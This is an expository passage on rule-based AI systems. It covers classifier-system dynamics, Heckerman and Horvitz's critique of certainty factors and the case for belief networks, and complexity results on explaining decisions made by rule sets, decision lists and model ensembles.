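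The number of inputs per node affects whether a small change spreads through the network. Suppose every node has K inputs and a function chosen at random, so that changing one input changes the node's next state half the time. Each node also feeds K others on average, so switching one node alters an average of K/2 nodes on the next step. If K is less than 2, the disturbance dies out. If K is 3, it grows by half on every step, and in a large network about 58 nodes will differ after ten steps.

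The result may not hold for classifier rules, because they are not random functions. The condition 1#### gives a node sixteen inputs, enough to expect extreme instability if the node's function were random. But the node comes on if any of the sixteen is on, so changing one input matters only when the other fifteen are off. A rule base with many general conditions may therefore be more stable than a random network with as many connections.

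Forrest and Miller were particularly interested in self-sustaining activity, where messages keep one another going without further input, as A and B do in the pump. They considered such loops one of the most powerful constructs available to a classifier system, because loops let the system do more than respond to its current input. They plotted self-sustaining activity against the number of rules, for sets of up to about 200 rules in which 33% or 50% of the symbols were #.

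It isn't hard to see why both quantities should matter. Take rules with a single condition, written at random. A # matches any digit, while a 0 or a 1 matches a random digit half the time. If a proportion p of the symbols are #s, a condition with L positions matches a random message with probability

((1 + p) / 2)^L

Activity sustains itself only if each message triggers about one rule on average, so the number of rules has to be at least about one divided by the probability that a message triggers a given rule. With eight-digit messages, that is about 26 rules if a third of the symbols are #s, but only 10 if half are. With sixteen digits, the figures rise to about 660 and 100.

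Near these thresholds, a few extra rules could turn a rule base that always stops into one that keeps itself running. Forrest and Miller expected such sudden changes and called them phase transitions, after the term in physics for changes like water freezing. They also thought systems would probably perform particularly well or badly within narrow ranges. Sudden changes would make such a system hard to maintain, since the rule that pushes it past the threshold may look exactly like the others. However, the calculation applies to random rules, and a person writing rules usually has some idea which messages will trigger which.

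In what is probably their most interesting experiment, Forrest and Miller examined rule sets that had learned a letter-prediction task. If a classifier system learned to solve problems through long chains of reasoning, its network should develop more internal structure as it improved. In a preliminary analysis, the overall structure of the network did not change significantly even after a good deal of learning. They concluded that classifier systems, or at least this one, may not use internal chains of reasoning to solve problems.

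Here the method answered a question about a whole rule base that nobody could have settled by reading its rules one at a time. The answer fits the reported difficulty of getting these systems to learn long chains. But it comes from a preliminary look at one task, and it doesn't quite rule out reasoning in chains. A random rule base already contains some chains, and learning could strengthen the useful ones without adding any connections. A more direct test would be to break the chains and see whether the predictions got worse.

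### What attractors leave out

Forrest and Miller proposed using attractors to describe qualities that people care about in a system. Each attractor has a basin of attraction, the set of states from which the system reaches that attractor. They called a system robust if a small disturbance leaves it in the same basin, and responsive if significantly different inputs send it to different attractors.

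By this standard, the pump is not robust against the stop button when A and B are both on, because a single press always moves it to the other running attractor. Yet the pump keeps running, which its owner would call a fault. If the same four rules ran a mine's ventilation fan, where a stray signal might otherwise cut off the air, the owner might well be pleased. The equations are identical in both cases, and they don't specify which behaviour anybody wanted, or even that A and B together mean "running". A person has to supply that interpretation, which gets harder as the number of nodes grows.

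Attractors are also limited because they describe only what happens in the long run. Forrest and Miller observed that people who study dynamical systems usually let a system run for a long time before looking at it, and ignore how it got there. They doubted that a learning system in a changing environment would ever settle down. Even if it did, they wrote, how it got there would be at least as interesting as the behaviour it settled into.

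The door controller, with its default rule and its exception, shows this more clearly. It has no loops, so when nobody is at the door its list is empty, and the empty list is its only attractor. Deleting the exception would make the door open for everybody, but the attractor would stay the same. Holding the input fixed avoids this problem, because the state the system settles into is then its answer, but the analysis has to be repeated for each of the sixteen possible inputs. Even for the pump, the attractors didn't explain the faulty button without the table of what each press does in each state.

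Learning raises a further problem. Farmer distinguishes three speeds of change in a system like this: messages change on every cycle, strengths more slowly, and rules more slowly still. The network analysis of the pump treats the strengths and rules as fixed. That is fine for rules that a person wrote and left alone, but in a learning system the equations become outdated as the strengths and rules change.

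Forrest and Miller suggested comparing the network before and after the genetic algorithm alters a rule, to measure how much the change disrupts it. They thought a random change should have some measurable effect without disrupting everything. The same comparison could help a person who edits rules by hand, and much of it requires no simulation. One can draw an arrow from each message to every message whose equation mentions it. The edit cannot affect any message that can't be reached by following arrows from the edited part. In the pump, no arrow leaves PUMP, so no change to R4's condition can affect A or B, provided that the list has enough room. If the arrows form no loops, the list must settle after the input stops changing, within as many cycles as there are arrows in the longest chain. A computer can check for these paths and loops quickly, even in very large rule bases.

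Finding all the attractors takes more work, but software for it has improved a lot, mainly because biologists use Boolean networks to model how genes switch one another on and off. These programs work from the network's equations instead of listing every state. For example, a program can find the pump's steady states by requiring each node's next value to equal its present one. That gives A = B and B = A, and a solver for logical formulas finds the two solutions, both on and both off. Applying the equations twice gives A = A and B = B, which all four states satisfy, so the other two must form a cycle of length two. These programs can commonly handle networks of tens to a few hundred nodes if most nodes have only a few inputs. If every possible message could occur, a few hundred nodes would correspond to messages of only about eight digits.

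It may sometimes be enough to steer a network without predicting everything it does. Moschoyiannis (2022), in *Evolution of control with learning classifier systems*, used XCS, a modern learning classifier system without a message list, to find rules that control Boolean networks. Each rule's condition describes the network's current state in 0s, 1s and #s, and its action switches particular nodes on or off. In the networks studied, such rules could take the system to an attractor from any state. In the pump, a rule of this kind could remove 101 whenever A was off and B was on, which would shut the pump down without anyone having to time a button press. However, the controller is another rule base, and understanding the combined system would mean working out how the controller's rules interact with the network's.

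## Does a rule keep its meaning when other rules are added?

Adding one harmless-looking rule shut the pump off. Yet a common argument for rule-based systems was that they are easy to extend. Davis and King reasoned that since no rule calls another, a person can add or delete a rule without editing the rest, a property they called modularity. To demonstrate it, they suggested removing rules one after another, since many systems would go on behaving more or less reasonably.

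*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of "modular". A rule base is syntactically modular if one can add or delete rules without rewriting the others and the interpreter still runs. It is semantically modular if the other rules also remain as valid as they were. The paper's example of a rule that passes both tests is "IF A and B are parallel lines, THEN A and B do not intersect", which no added rule can make false, even one that contradicts it. The myth is the belief that the two properties go together. Heckerman and Horvitz argued that all rules are syntactically modular by design, but that rules about uncertain matters, such as what a symptom indicates, are rarely semantically modular.

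### Certainty factors

They tested this on the certainty-factor model, which Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised in the mid-1970s for MYCIN. Van der Gaag (1988) noted in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory* that many later expert systems adopted the model, not least because its calculations are so simple.

A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that an expert attaches to a rule. It measures how much the condition, if true, should change one's belief in the conclusion. A factor of 1 means that the condition proves the conclusion, −1 means that it disproves it, and 0 means that it makes no difference. If two rules with positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, the system combines them into

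a + b(1 − a)

Heckerman's encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates this with a story about a Mr. Holmes. Dr. Watson phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson is a practical joker, so the rule from his call to the alarm has a factor of only 0.5. Mrs. Gibbons also phones. She has an occasional drinking problem but is more reliable than Watson, so her rule has a factor of 0.9. Together the calls support the alarm with 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. When one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition, the system multiplies the second rule's factor by the support for its condition. The rule "IF alarm THEN burglary" has a factor of 0.99, so the two calls support a burglary with 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94.

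That 0.94 isn't the probability of a burglary. Heckerman showed that the combining formula agrees exactly with probability theory if a positive factor c means "multiply the odds by 1/(1 − c)", where the odds are the probability that the conclusion is true divided by the probability that it is false. On this reading, Watson's call doubles the odds that the alarm is ringing, Mrs. Gibbons's call multiplies them by ten, and both together multiply them by twenty, which is what 0.95 stands for. The alarm's factor of 0.99 multiplies the odds of a burglary by a hundred. If the probability was one in 10,000 beforehand, it is still only about one in a hundred. (A negative factor −c multiplies the odds by 1 − c, so −0.5 halves them.)

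Shortliffe and Buchanan had defined the factors differently, so that a positive factor moves the probability part of the way to 1 and a negative factor moves it part of the way to 0. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that this definition makes the order of the evidence matter. If a conclusion starts at a probability of 0.4 and the factors are 0.7 and −0.5, it ends at 0.41 when the favourable evidence comes first and at 0.76 when it comes last. If the factors multiply the odds instead, it ends at 0.53 either way. He also proved that any scheme with the properties Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted, including indifference to order, must be equivalent to multiplying odds.

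The right multiplier for a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Watson phones with probability 0.8 if the alarm is ringing and 0.4 if it isn't, so the ratio is two. A rule with a fixed multiplier is semantically modular only if the likelihood ratio stays the same whatever other evidence has already come in.

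A rule sometimes keeps its meaning when other rules are added. Suppose one urn contains one white ball and two black ones, and another contains two white balls and one black one. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, putting each back before drawing the next. Each black ball doubles the odds that this is the mostly black urn, regardless of the earlier draws. But if the balls stay out, a second black ball proves that it is the mostly black urn, because the other urn had only one black ball.

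### Three jars of jelly beans

Putting the balls back no longer helps when there are three possibilities. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) describes three opaque jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one white bean and one black, jar 2 holds two white, and jar 3 holds two black. Someone picks a jar at random, draws a bean, puts it back and draws again from the same jar. What factor should the rule "IF black THEN jar 1" have?

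Each jar starts with a probability of 1/3. A black bean comes up half the time from jar 1, never from jar 2 and always from jar 3. Multiplying each starting probability by these chances gives 1/6, 0 and 1/3, which add up to 1/2. Dividing each result by this total gives new probabilities of 1/3, 0 and 2/3. Jar 1 is as probable as before, so the factor should be 0.

If the first bean was white, that rules out jar 3. A black bean on the second draw then rules out jar 2, so it must be jar 1.

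| A black bean comes up | Probability of jar 1 before | Probability of jar 1 after | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the first draw | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| after a white bean | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| after a black bean | 1/3 | 1/5 | −0.5 |

The observation and the previous belief in jar 1 are the same in all three cases, yet the correct factors run from −0.5 to 1, so no single number on the rule can be right each time. This is because the alternative to jar 1 is "jar 2 or jar 3", and the earlier draws change which of those two is more likely. Heckerman and Horvitz report a proof that this happens whenever there are three or more mutually exclusive possibilities and at least two pieces of evidence bear on one of them. Most diagnosis meets these conditions. MYCIN, for example, had to distinguish many more than two organisms.

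One can describe the jars with rules by writing a separate rule for each history of draws. For two draws, jar 1 alone needs six rules, two for the colour of the first bean and four for the possible pairs. All six are correct, but a reader would have trouble guessing from them that there are three jars with two beans each.

### The alarm and the earthquake

Holmes now remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and he turns on the radio. Heckerman adds two sensible rules, "IF newscast THEN earthquake" with a factor of 0.9998 and "IF earthquake THEN alarm" with a factor of 0.95. The table compares the five rules' factors for a burglary with the correct factors, which follow from the probabilities Heckerman assigns to the same events.

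| What Holmes has heard | Factor from the rules | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|
| both phone calls | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| an earthquake report on the radio | 0.94 | 0 |
| both phone calls and the report | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The rules do very well when the phone calls are the only evidence. But if Holmes hears only the earthquake report, they chain from the newscast to the earthquake, the alarm and then the burglary, and raise the odds of a burglary about seventeenfold. In the last row, they shift the odds in the wrong direction. The report should weaken the case for a burglary because the earthquake explains the ringing, but the rules treat the report as further support for the alarm and therefore for a burglary.

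Heckerman traces such errors to two assumptions, a distinction he credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first, the principle of detachment, is that a rule applies in the same way however the system established its condition. But the rule "IF alarm THEN burglary" works well when Holmes infers the alarm from phone calls and badly when he infers it from an earthquake. The second, the principle of locality, is that a rule applies in the same way whatever else is true. If someone tried to repair the rule base by adding "IF earthquake THEN burglary" with a factor of −0.7, that rule would count against a burglary even when nobody had phoned, although an earthquake then has no bearing on burglaries.

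Heckerman gives a similar example in which radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths from the Chernobyl disaster. If each report had a factor of, say, 0.5, the three would combine to 0.875. But if all three came from the same telephone interview, the correct figure would be close to 0.5.

As with the jars, one can get the right answers by writing a rule for every combination of observations. In the version of the story that Heckerman and Horvitz used in 1987, only one neighbour phones, and four rules deal with the burglary:

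- IF there is a phone call and an earthquake report, THEN burglary (0.1).
- IF there is a phone call and no earthquake report, THEN burglary (0.8).
- IF there is no phone call but an earthquake report, THEN burglary (−0.01).
- IF there is neither, THEN burglary (−0.05).

Heckerman and Horvitz imagine a garbled broadcast, so that Holmes would have to work out from many small clues whether there had been an earthquake. If each combination of present and absent clues needs its own rule, two clues need four rules, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million.

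Only one of the four rules can match at a time, so they never interfere with one another and the rule base gains semantic modularity. Each rule is reliable, but a few rules can no longer cover many situations in combination, which was the advantage Holland wanted from them. The rule base also loses its syntactic modularity and is no longer easy to extend, because adding a clue requires splitting every existing rule in two.

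### Belief networks

Heckerman and Horvitz recommended a different representation, the belief network, also called a Bayesian network. Its nodes represent the uncertain events, here the burglary, the earthquake, the alarm, the newscast and the two phone calls. An arc from one node to another means that the probability of the second may depend on the first. In this network, arcs run from the burglary and the earthquake to the alarm, from the earthquake to the newscast, and from the alarm to each phone call.

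The absence of an arc from the burglary to Watson's call also has a meaning. Once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, learning of a burglary doesn't change how likely he thinks Watson is to phone. If Watson might be the burglar, this would be wrong, and Holmes would draw the arc. In the certainty-factor model, the expert can't make this choice, because the combining formulas have assumptions about independence built in.

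Each node has a small table of probabilities, with an entry for every combination of the nodes that point to it. The alarm has four:

| | No earthquake | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| No burglary | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Burglary | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Without an earthquake, the alarm is 95 times as likely to ring if there is a burglary as if there isn't. During an earthquake, it is only 4.8 times as likely. This interaction between earthquakes and burglaries follows from the four numbers, so nobody had to write a rule for it. Multiplying the entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete combination of events, and we can use sums and ratios of those probabilities to answer any question about the story. This calculation gives the correct factors for Holmes.

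The whole network needs twelve probabilities, but six yes-or-no variables would need 63 without any assumptions about independence. According to Heckerman, experts can also supply these numbers more easily, because people prefer to judge how likely an effect is given its cause. A doctor can say how often a disease causes a symptom, but how strongly the symptom points to the disease depends on how common that disease is and how common all other diseases with the same symptom are. A rule from symptom to disease may therefore need a new factor when another disease with that symptom starts to spread.

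A network is still modular, but in a weaker, local sense. In the 1987 paper, Holmes realises that it is the first of April and remembers the prank he played on his neighbour a year earlier. He adds a node for April Fools' Day and an arc from it to the phone call. He adds no arc to the newscast because he assumes that radio announcers are unlikely to play pranks. The new node needs its own entry, but the only existing table that has to change is the phone call's. With a rule for every combination, the same change would double the number of rules. But the expert still has to think about the rest of the network to decide where the new node needs arcs. If they miss one, the network will be wrong with no visible sign of the error.

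### What belief networks cost

The size of a node's table doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so an alarm with ten possible causes would need 1,024 probabilities. The growth is still exponential, but it is a problem only for nodes with many causes. Heckerman and Horvitz thought this would take no more work, and usually less, than forcing the same dependencies into rules. That seems right for the Holmes example, but large systems still needed a great many probabilities. *Heckerthoughts*, a retrospective by Heckerman (2023), describes Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Extending it to more than 60 diseases and 100 features would have required one pathologist to estimate almost ten thousand probabilities, even if the features were independent given the disease. Heckerman spent much of his doctorate finding ways to reduce this work, such as letting the pathologist group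 together diseases that a feature did not distinguish. In some networks, calculating exact answers is also too slow, so programs have to approximate them.

Shortliffe later accepted much of the criticism of his model. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe (1992) described the model's limitations and recommended belief networks as a promising approach.

MYCIN performed as well as human specialists, even though it broke several of the conditions that certainty factors require. Its experts supplied the factors as though they were rough probabilities of the conclusion, when a factor is supposed to represent a change in belief. In his 1985 paper, Heckerman cites an analysis by Gregory Cooper and William Clancey, who altered the factors and found that the system's performance didn't depend strongly on them. The first version of Pathfinder also worked well, although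 Heckerman and his colleagues knew that its independence assumption was inaccurate. A rule base can apparently give good advice even when its numbers don't mean what they should. These results weaken the practical case against certainty factors, at least for those programs, but a reader who takes a factor at face value will still misjudge what the rule contributes.

Heckerman's retrospective describes the assumptions behind certainty factors as less extreme than those of the simplest probabilistic method, which treats all the evidence as independent once the diagnosis is known. The encyclopedia article calls them stronger in one respect. The two judgements are compatible. The rules for Holmes correctly allow the two phone calls to be related, because both depend on the alarm. But when several rules lead directly to the same conclusion, the certainty-factor model requires their evidence to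 be independent both if the conclusion is true and if it is false. With three or more possibilities, that assumption is nearly always too strong.

The combining formula has also outlasted the model. Lucas (2001), in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, returned to certainty factors after most researchers had stopped studying them. One certainty-factor-like structure is the noisy-OR, a common shortcut for filling in large tables. It assumes that each cause has an independent chance of producing the effect. If a burglary sets off the alarm with probability 0.95 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, both together set it off with probability 0.95 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.96, which is the figure in Holmes's table. This is the old formula a + b(1 − a), now applied from causes to their effect, and it needs only one number per cause.

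### Are rules without numbers modular?

By contrast, Heckerman and Horvitz considered rules that hold for certain to be modular. Their 1987 paper states that this requires beliefs held with certainty to be monotonic, meaning that new facts never cancel old conclusions. The rule about parallel lines meets this requirement, but many rules that have no numbers attached do not.

In all three examples, what a rule does depends on which other rules are present, even though none of the rules involves uncertainty. The door controller's general rule fully describes the door's behavior only until someone adds the exception. The pump's R3 has a negated condition, so any new rule that posts a stop message can prevent it from acting. In the cold room, HEAT turns the heating on, and SAVE then deletes the fact that it is on.

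The door's general rule and Holmes's alarm rule both have exceptions. Heckerman explains an uncertain rule as a summary of hidden influences, such as whatever might keep an alarm from ringing during a burglary. The number attached to such a rule accounts for exceptions that nobody has listed, whereas a default hierarchy lists them as further rules. In both cases, learning about an exception changes how far the general rule can be relied on. A rule avoids this only if it has no exceptions and nothing can withdraw its conclusion.

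Definitions, such as that of a grandparent in a logic program, often meet that standard, so a reader can rely on them without looking at the rest. But no method can work out the consequences of every set of such sentences, because a programmer can use them to describe Minsky's counter machine without negation or deletion.

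## Are rules that only vote on an answer easier to explain?

Suppose that each rule in a system uses only the input, never another rule's output, and that the system combines the rules' answers once and stops. Such a system has no loops, and its answer doesn't depend on timing or on the order of the rules. The simplest way to combine the answers is an OR, in which the system answers yes if at least one rule matches and no otherwise. In a majority vote, every rule votes yes or no and the larger side wins. In a weighted vote, as in XCS, some rules count for more than others.

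Finding out what an answer depended on can take too long for any computer, even when a rule base combines its rules with OR. Such a rule base ought to be about as easy to explain as a rule base can be, because each rule keeps its meaning when somebody adds others.

### A reason that is in neither rule

A bank lends money to anyone who matches at least one of two rules:

- Rule 1: IF x AND y, THEN yes.
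- Rule 2: IF NOT x AND z, THEN yes.

Here x means that the applicant is over 60, y that they own a home, and z that they have a job. A 65-year-old woman with a home and a job gets a loan under Rule 1. The bank can truthfully tell her that it lends to homeowners over 60, but she may well conclude that her age helped. It didn't, because at 40 she would have got the loan under Rule 2. Having a home and a job is enough to get a loan at any age, although the condition "y and z" appears in neither rule.

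A set of input values like this is called a sufficient reason (some researchers say "abductive explanation"). As long as those values stay the same, so does the system's answer, whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one of its values means the rest no longer guarantee the answer. The decision on the woman's loan has two minimal sufficient reasons, "x and y" and "y and z".

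Someone who wants to know whether the bank discriminates by age needs the second reason. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out that some algorithms can miss such reasons, because they look only for enough reasons to cover every case in which the answer is yes. Rules 1 and 2 already cover every successful applicant, so "y and z" is redundant. Adding it as a third rule would make the rule base longer but easier to explain, without changing any answer. A program that removes redundant rules would delete it again.

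The two rules are also equivalent to a decision tree that tests age first and then either the home or the job. With a depth of two and four leaves, it is supposedly small enough for anyone to simulate, but none of its branches contains the reason "y and z".

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give further examples from decision lists, in which the first matching rule determines the answer. In one, a rule with four conditions matches, but two of the four are enough to fix the answer. Another, slightly simplified, has three entries:

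- IF a AND b, THEN no.
- ELSE IF NOT c, THEN yes.
- ELSE no.

If a, b and c all hold, the first rule, which doesn't test c, gives the answer no. But c is a sufficient reason for that answer by itself, because the only rule that could give the answer yes cannot match while c holds.

### Checking a reason

Checking whether "y and z" is a sufficient reason means fixing both values and simplifying the rules. Rule 1 becomes "IF x, THEN yes" and Rule 2 becomes "IF NOT x, THEN yes". One of them always matches, so the reason is sufficient. The same procedure for any OR of rules is to delete the rules that the fixed values contradict, remove the conditions that those values satisfy, and check whether the remaining rules cover every combination of the other inputs. With 50 other inputs, there are about a quadrillion combinations.

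This last question is the tautology problem of logic, which is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "no" always has a proof that we can check quickly. Here the proof would be a counterexample, such as an applicant with a home and a job whom the bank turns down. A "yes" may have no short proof, since we have to rule out every possible counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

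Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, proved that finding a minimal reason is hard even if no rule has more than three conditions. Their proof uses the smallest possible reason, the empty set, which is sufficient exactly when the rule base gives every input the same answer. A program that always found minimal reasons quickly could also tell quickly whether any input gets the answer no, which is the tautology problem again. Logicians have long known a quick test for this when no rule has more than two conditions, as in the bank's case. But Ordyniak and colleagues showed that under a majority vote, explanation is hard even when each voter is a single rule with at most two conditions and a default answer for inputs that don't match.

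The bank can still quote the rule that matched. Under an OR, that rule is always a sufficient reason for a yes, and it is easy to find. Trimming it to what the answer required is harder. According to Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, finding a minimal reason is hard for a class called D^P, which combines two kinds of question. Showing that the remaining values are enough is a coNP question. Showing that no smaller selection of them would do is an NP question, where a "yes" has a quick proof. Under a majority vote, the bank could not even quote a rule as its reason, because one matching rule usually doesn't settle the outcome.

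A refusal needs a different kind of explanation because it happens when no rule matches. The explanation has to include facts that together block every rule. Suppose a man of 65 has neither a home nor a job. The missing home blocks Rule 1, and either his age or the missing job blocks Rule 2. Such an explanation can be checked quickly by going through the rules, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Ordyniak and colleagues proved this by reduction from the well-known problem of picking as few items as possible while taking at least one from every list.

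Checking a reason is much easier for a decision tree. It is enough to remove every branch that contradicts the fixed values and see whether the remaining leaves all give the same answer. Repeating this test while dropping one value at a time produces a minimal reason. Ordyniak and colleagues were struck by the contrast with rule sets, which they call the trees' "seemingly simpler cousins".

The difference comes from overlap. The branches of a tree exclude one another, so if their shares of the inputs add up to one, they cover every input. In the bank's case, once y and z are fixed, "IF x" covers half the cases and "IF NOT x" covers the other half, so together they cover them all. If several rules can match the same input, the sum counts some inputs more than once, and a total of one no longer shows that the rules cover everything.

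### Explaining the vote and explaining the voters

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to explain an ensemble, which is a group of models that vote, with how hard it is to explain one of its members. It uses a standard from Pablo Barceló and colleagues called computational interpretability, under which a model is interpretable if a computer can explain its answers efficiently.

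They considered five kinds of explanation. The table shows each one for the 65-year-old woman with a home and a job, assuming that any input that isn't fixed is equally likely to be true or false.

| Explanation | Question | Answer for her loan |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Do these values fix the answer? | a home and a job do |
| Minimum sufficient reason | How few values can fix the answer? | two |
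| Minimum change | How few inputs must change to reverse the answer? | one (losing the home) |
| Count completions | If only some values are fixed, how often does the answer stay the same? | three times in four if only the home is fixed |
| Shapley value | How much did each input contribute? | age 0, home 3/8, job 1/8 |

An input's Shapley value is how much revealing it changes the chance of a yes, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. Before anything is known about an applicant, the chance of a loan is 1/2. Once everything is known about this woman, it is 1, so the three inputs share credit for the increase of 1/2. The rule that matched mentions her age but not her job, yet her job gets some of the credit and her age gets none. Age gets zero because its effects cancel out in the average. When only her home is known, learning her age raises the chance from 3/4 to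 1, but when only her job is known, it lowers the chance from 3/4 to 1/2.

Bassan and colleagues compared two simple models, decision trees and linear models, with ensembles of them. A linear model, like a scorecard, adds up points for each input and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. In the next table, "quick" means polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

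| Explanation | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | quick | coNP-complete | quick | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | quick | NP-complete | quick | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
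| Shapley value | quick | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many solutions a puzzle has. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP and coNP, as far as anyone knows. Even a computer that could instantly check any proposed sufficient reason would still have to search an enormous number of candidates for the smallest one.

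Nearly every calculation in the table becomes harder when the models vote. The exceptions are the last two rows for linear models, where one model is already hard to explain. Even there, Bassan and colleagues found a gap if the points are small whole numbers, because both calculations then become manageable for one model but not for an ensemble. They proved that neural networks have no such gap, since one can always rewrite an ensemble of networks as a single, larger network.

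The proof for trees and linear models turns an OR into a majority vote. Suppose there are n rules, and we add n − 1 voters that always vote yes. That makes 2n − 1 voters, so a majority is n. If no rule matches, only the n − 1 extra voters vote yes and the answer is no. If at least one rule matches, at least n voters vote yes and the answer is yes. The bank could do this by adding a third voter that approves everyone. Explaining a majority vote is therefore at least as hard as explaining an OR.

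### From trees to rules

The voters in the table are trees and linear models, but Bassan and colleagues proved most of the ensemble results for any kind of model that can output yes exactly when certain inputs have certain values, as an IF-THEN rule does. It is therefore a very safe inference that finding the minimum sufficient reason, counting completions and computing Shapley values are as hard for voting rules as for voting trees. Checking a sufficient reason and finding the minimum change need no such inference, because Ordyniak and colleagues proved those results directly for rule sets. Weights don't make any of these tasks easier in general, since a majority vote is a weighted vote with equal weights.

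Some weighted votes are easy to explain, however. If every rule has only one condition, the vote is a linear model. To check whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason for the answer, one can set every other input to the value that counts most against the answer and see whether the answer stays the same. (This too is an inference from the results for linear models.) The difficulty starts when rules combine conditions, which is usually why people want rules.

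All five kinds of explanation remain hard for ensembles even when each tree or linear model is kept below a small fixed size. Bassan and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes from combining the models' answers. This fits the results for rule sets, in which each rule was tiny.

Reducing the number of voters does help if they are trees. Two trees can be merged by attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, and more can be added in the same way. Three trees with ten leaves each become one tree with up to 1,000 leaves, which a computer can analyse easily, but a hundred such trees become one with up to 10^100 leaves. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five kinds of explanation can be computed in polynomial time. The fifth, the minimum sufficient reason, is NP-hard to find even for one tree, though a computer can still quickly find a sufficient reason from which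 no value can be dropped.

Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Two trees with 50 leaves each merge into a tree with at most 2,500 leaves, while the same 100 leaves split among twenty trees could produce about 95 trillion. Rule bases can benefit from this only if they have few rules. Ordyniak and colleagues showed that explanation becomes manageable when the total number of rules is small, however many conditions each rule has.

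Checking a sufficient reason is already hard for an ensemble of two linear models, and with five, finding the minimum sufficient reason is as hard as it is for large ensembles. For example, suppose two scorecards award the same points, but one approves totals above 100, the other approves totals below 100, and the bank lends if either approves. The bank then refuses only applicants who score exactly 100, so whether it ever refuses anyone depends on whether some selection of the points adds up to exactly 100. This is the subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues used in their proof. It is hard only when the numbers are very large. If each input is worth between one and ten points, a computer can list all the possible totals, so the result is probably less alarming for real scorecards than it sounds.

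### What solvers can do

These hardness results all concern the worst case, so they don't show how many real rule bases are hard. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves hardness for an OR of rules, random forests and some neural networks, but that doesn't mean they are all equally hard to explain in practice.

The usual approach uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. To explain the woman's loan, one starts with all three of her input values and tries to drop them one by one. Her age can go, because the solver proves that the bank could not refuse somebody with a home and a job. The home has to stay, because the bank could refuse somebody with a job if they were over 60 and had no home. The job has to stay too, because the bank could refuse somebody with a home if they were younger and had no job. These three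 checks leave "y and z". Trying to drop the job first would have left "x and y", so the explanation the woman receives depends on the order of the checks.

To avoid this, a solver can list all the minimal reasons, using the fact that every sufficient reason must include at least one input from each set of changes that would reverse the answer. The woman would lose her loan if she had no home, or if she were younger and had no job. A sufficient reason must therefore include her home and either her age or her job, which gives the same two reasons as before.

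Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this approach on decision lists that a standard learning program had produced from 72 datasets. They split each dataset in five ways, which gave 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules. Some of the resulting formulas had almost four million clauses. On a laptop, the solver found every minimal sufficient reason for every row of data, and it finished each list within the half-hour limit. Most rows had only one such reason.

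This is strong evidence that the worst case was rare in lists learned from ordinary data, especially since finding a reason is also hard for decision lists in theory. It is weaker evidence about voting. One rule determines each answer in a list, but the formula for a vote also has to add up the votes, which could slow a solver down.

Researchers have also applied solvers to ensembles of trees. Boosted trees produce numbers that the program adds up much like weighted votes. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to write them as logical formulas and then calculate minimal sufficient reasons. Such a reason guarantees only the answer, so it may ensure that the yes side wins without ensuring that it wins by much. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses another kind of solver for tree models.

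Another option is to translate the whole model into a form that is easier to analyze. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* does this with certain logical circuits, including ordered decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can merge again. A program can then calculate a single formula that captures all the sufficient reasons for a decision, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. But the circuit may be exponentially larger than the original rules. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) takes a similar approach to random forests.

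### Quick to compute, hard to read

Bassan and colleagues distinguish computational interpretability, which measures how much work a computer must do to produce an explanation, from the more common concern with what people understand. The few deep trees they prefer make explanations quicker to calculate, but a person may find a tree with thousands of leaves harder to read than a dozen short rules that vote.

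An explanation can also be correct and minimal but still too long. In the tests by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, the average length of a sufficient reason ranged from one input value to 15.8 across datasets. There may also be too many reasons to read. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) reports that their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for a single decision tree. Only experiments with human readers can show how much of this people can use.

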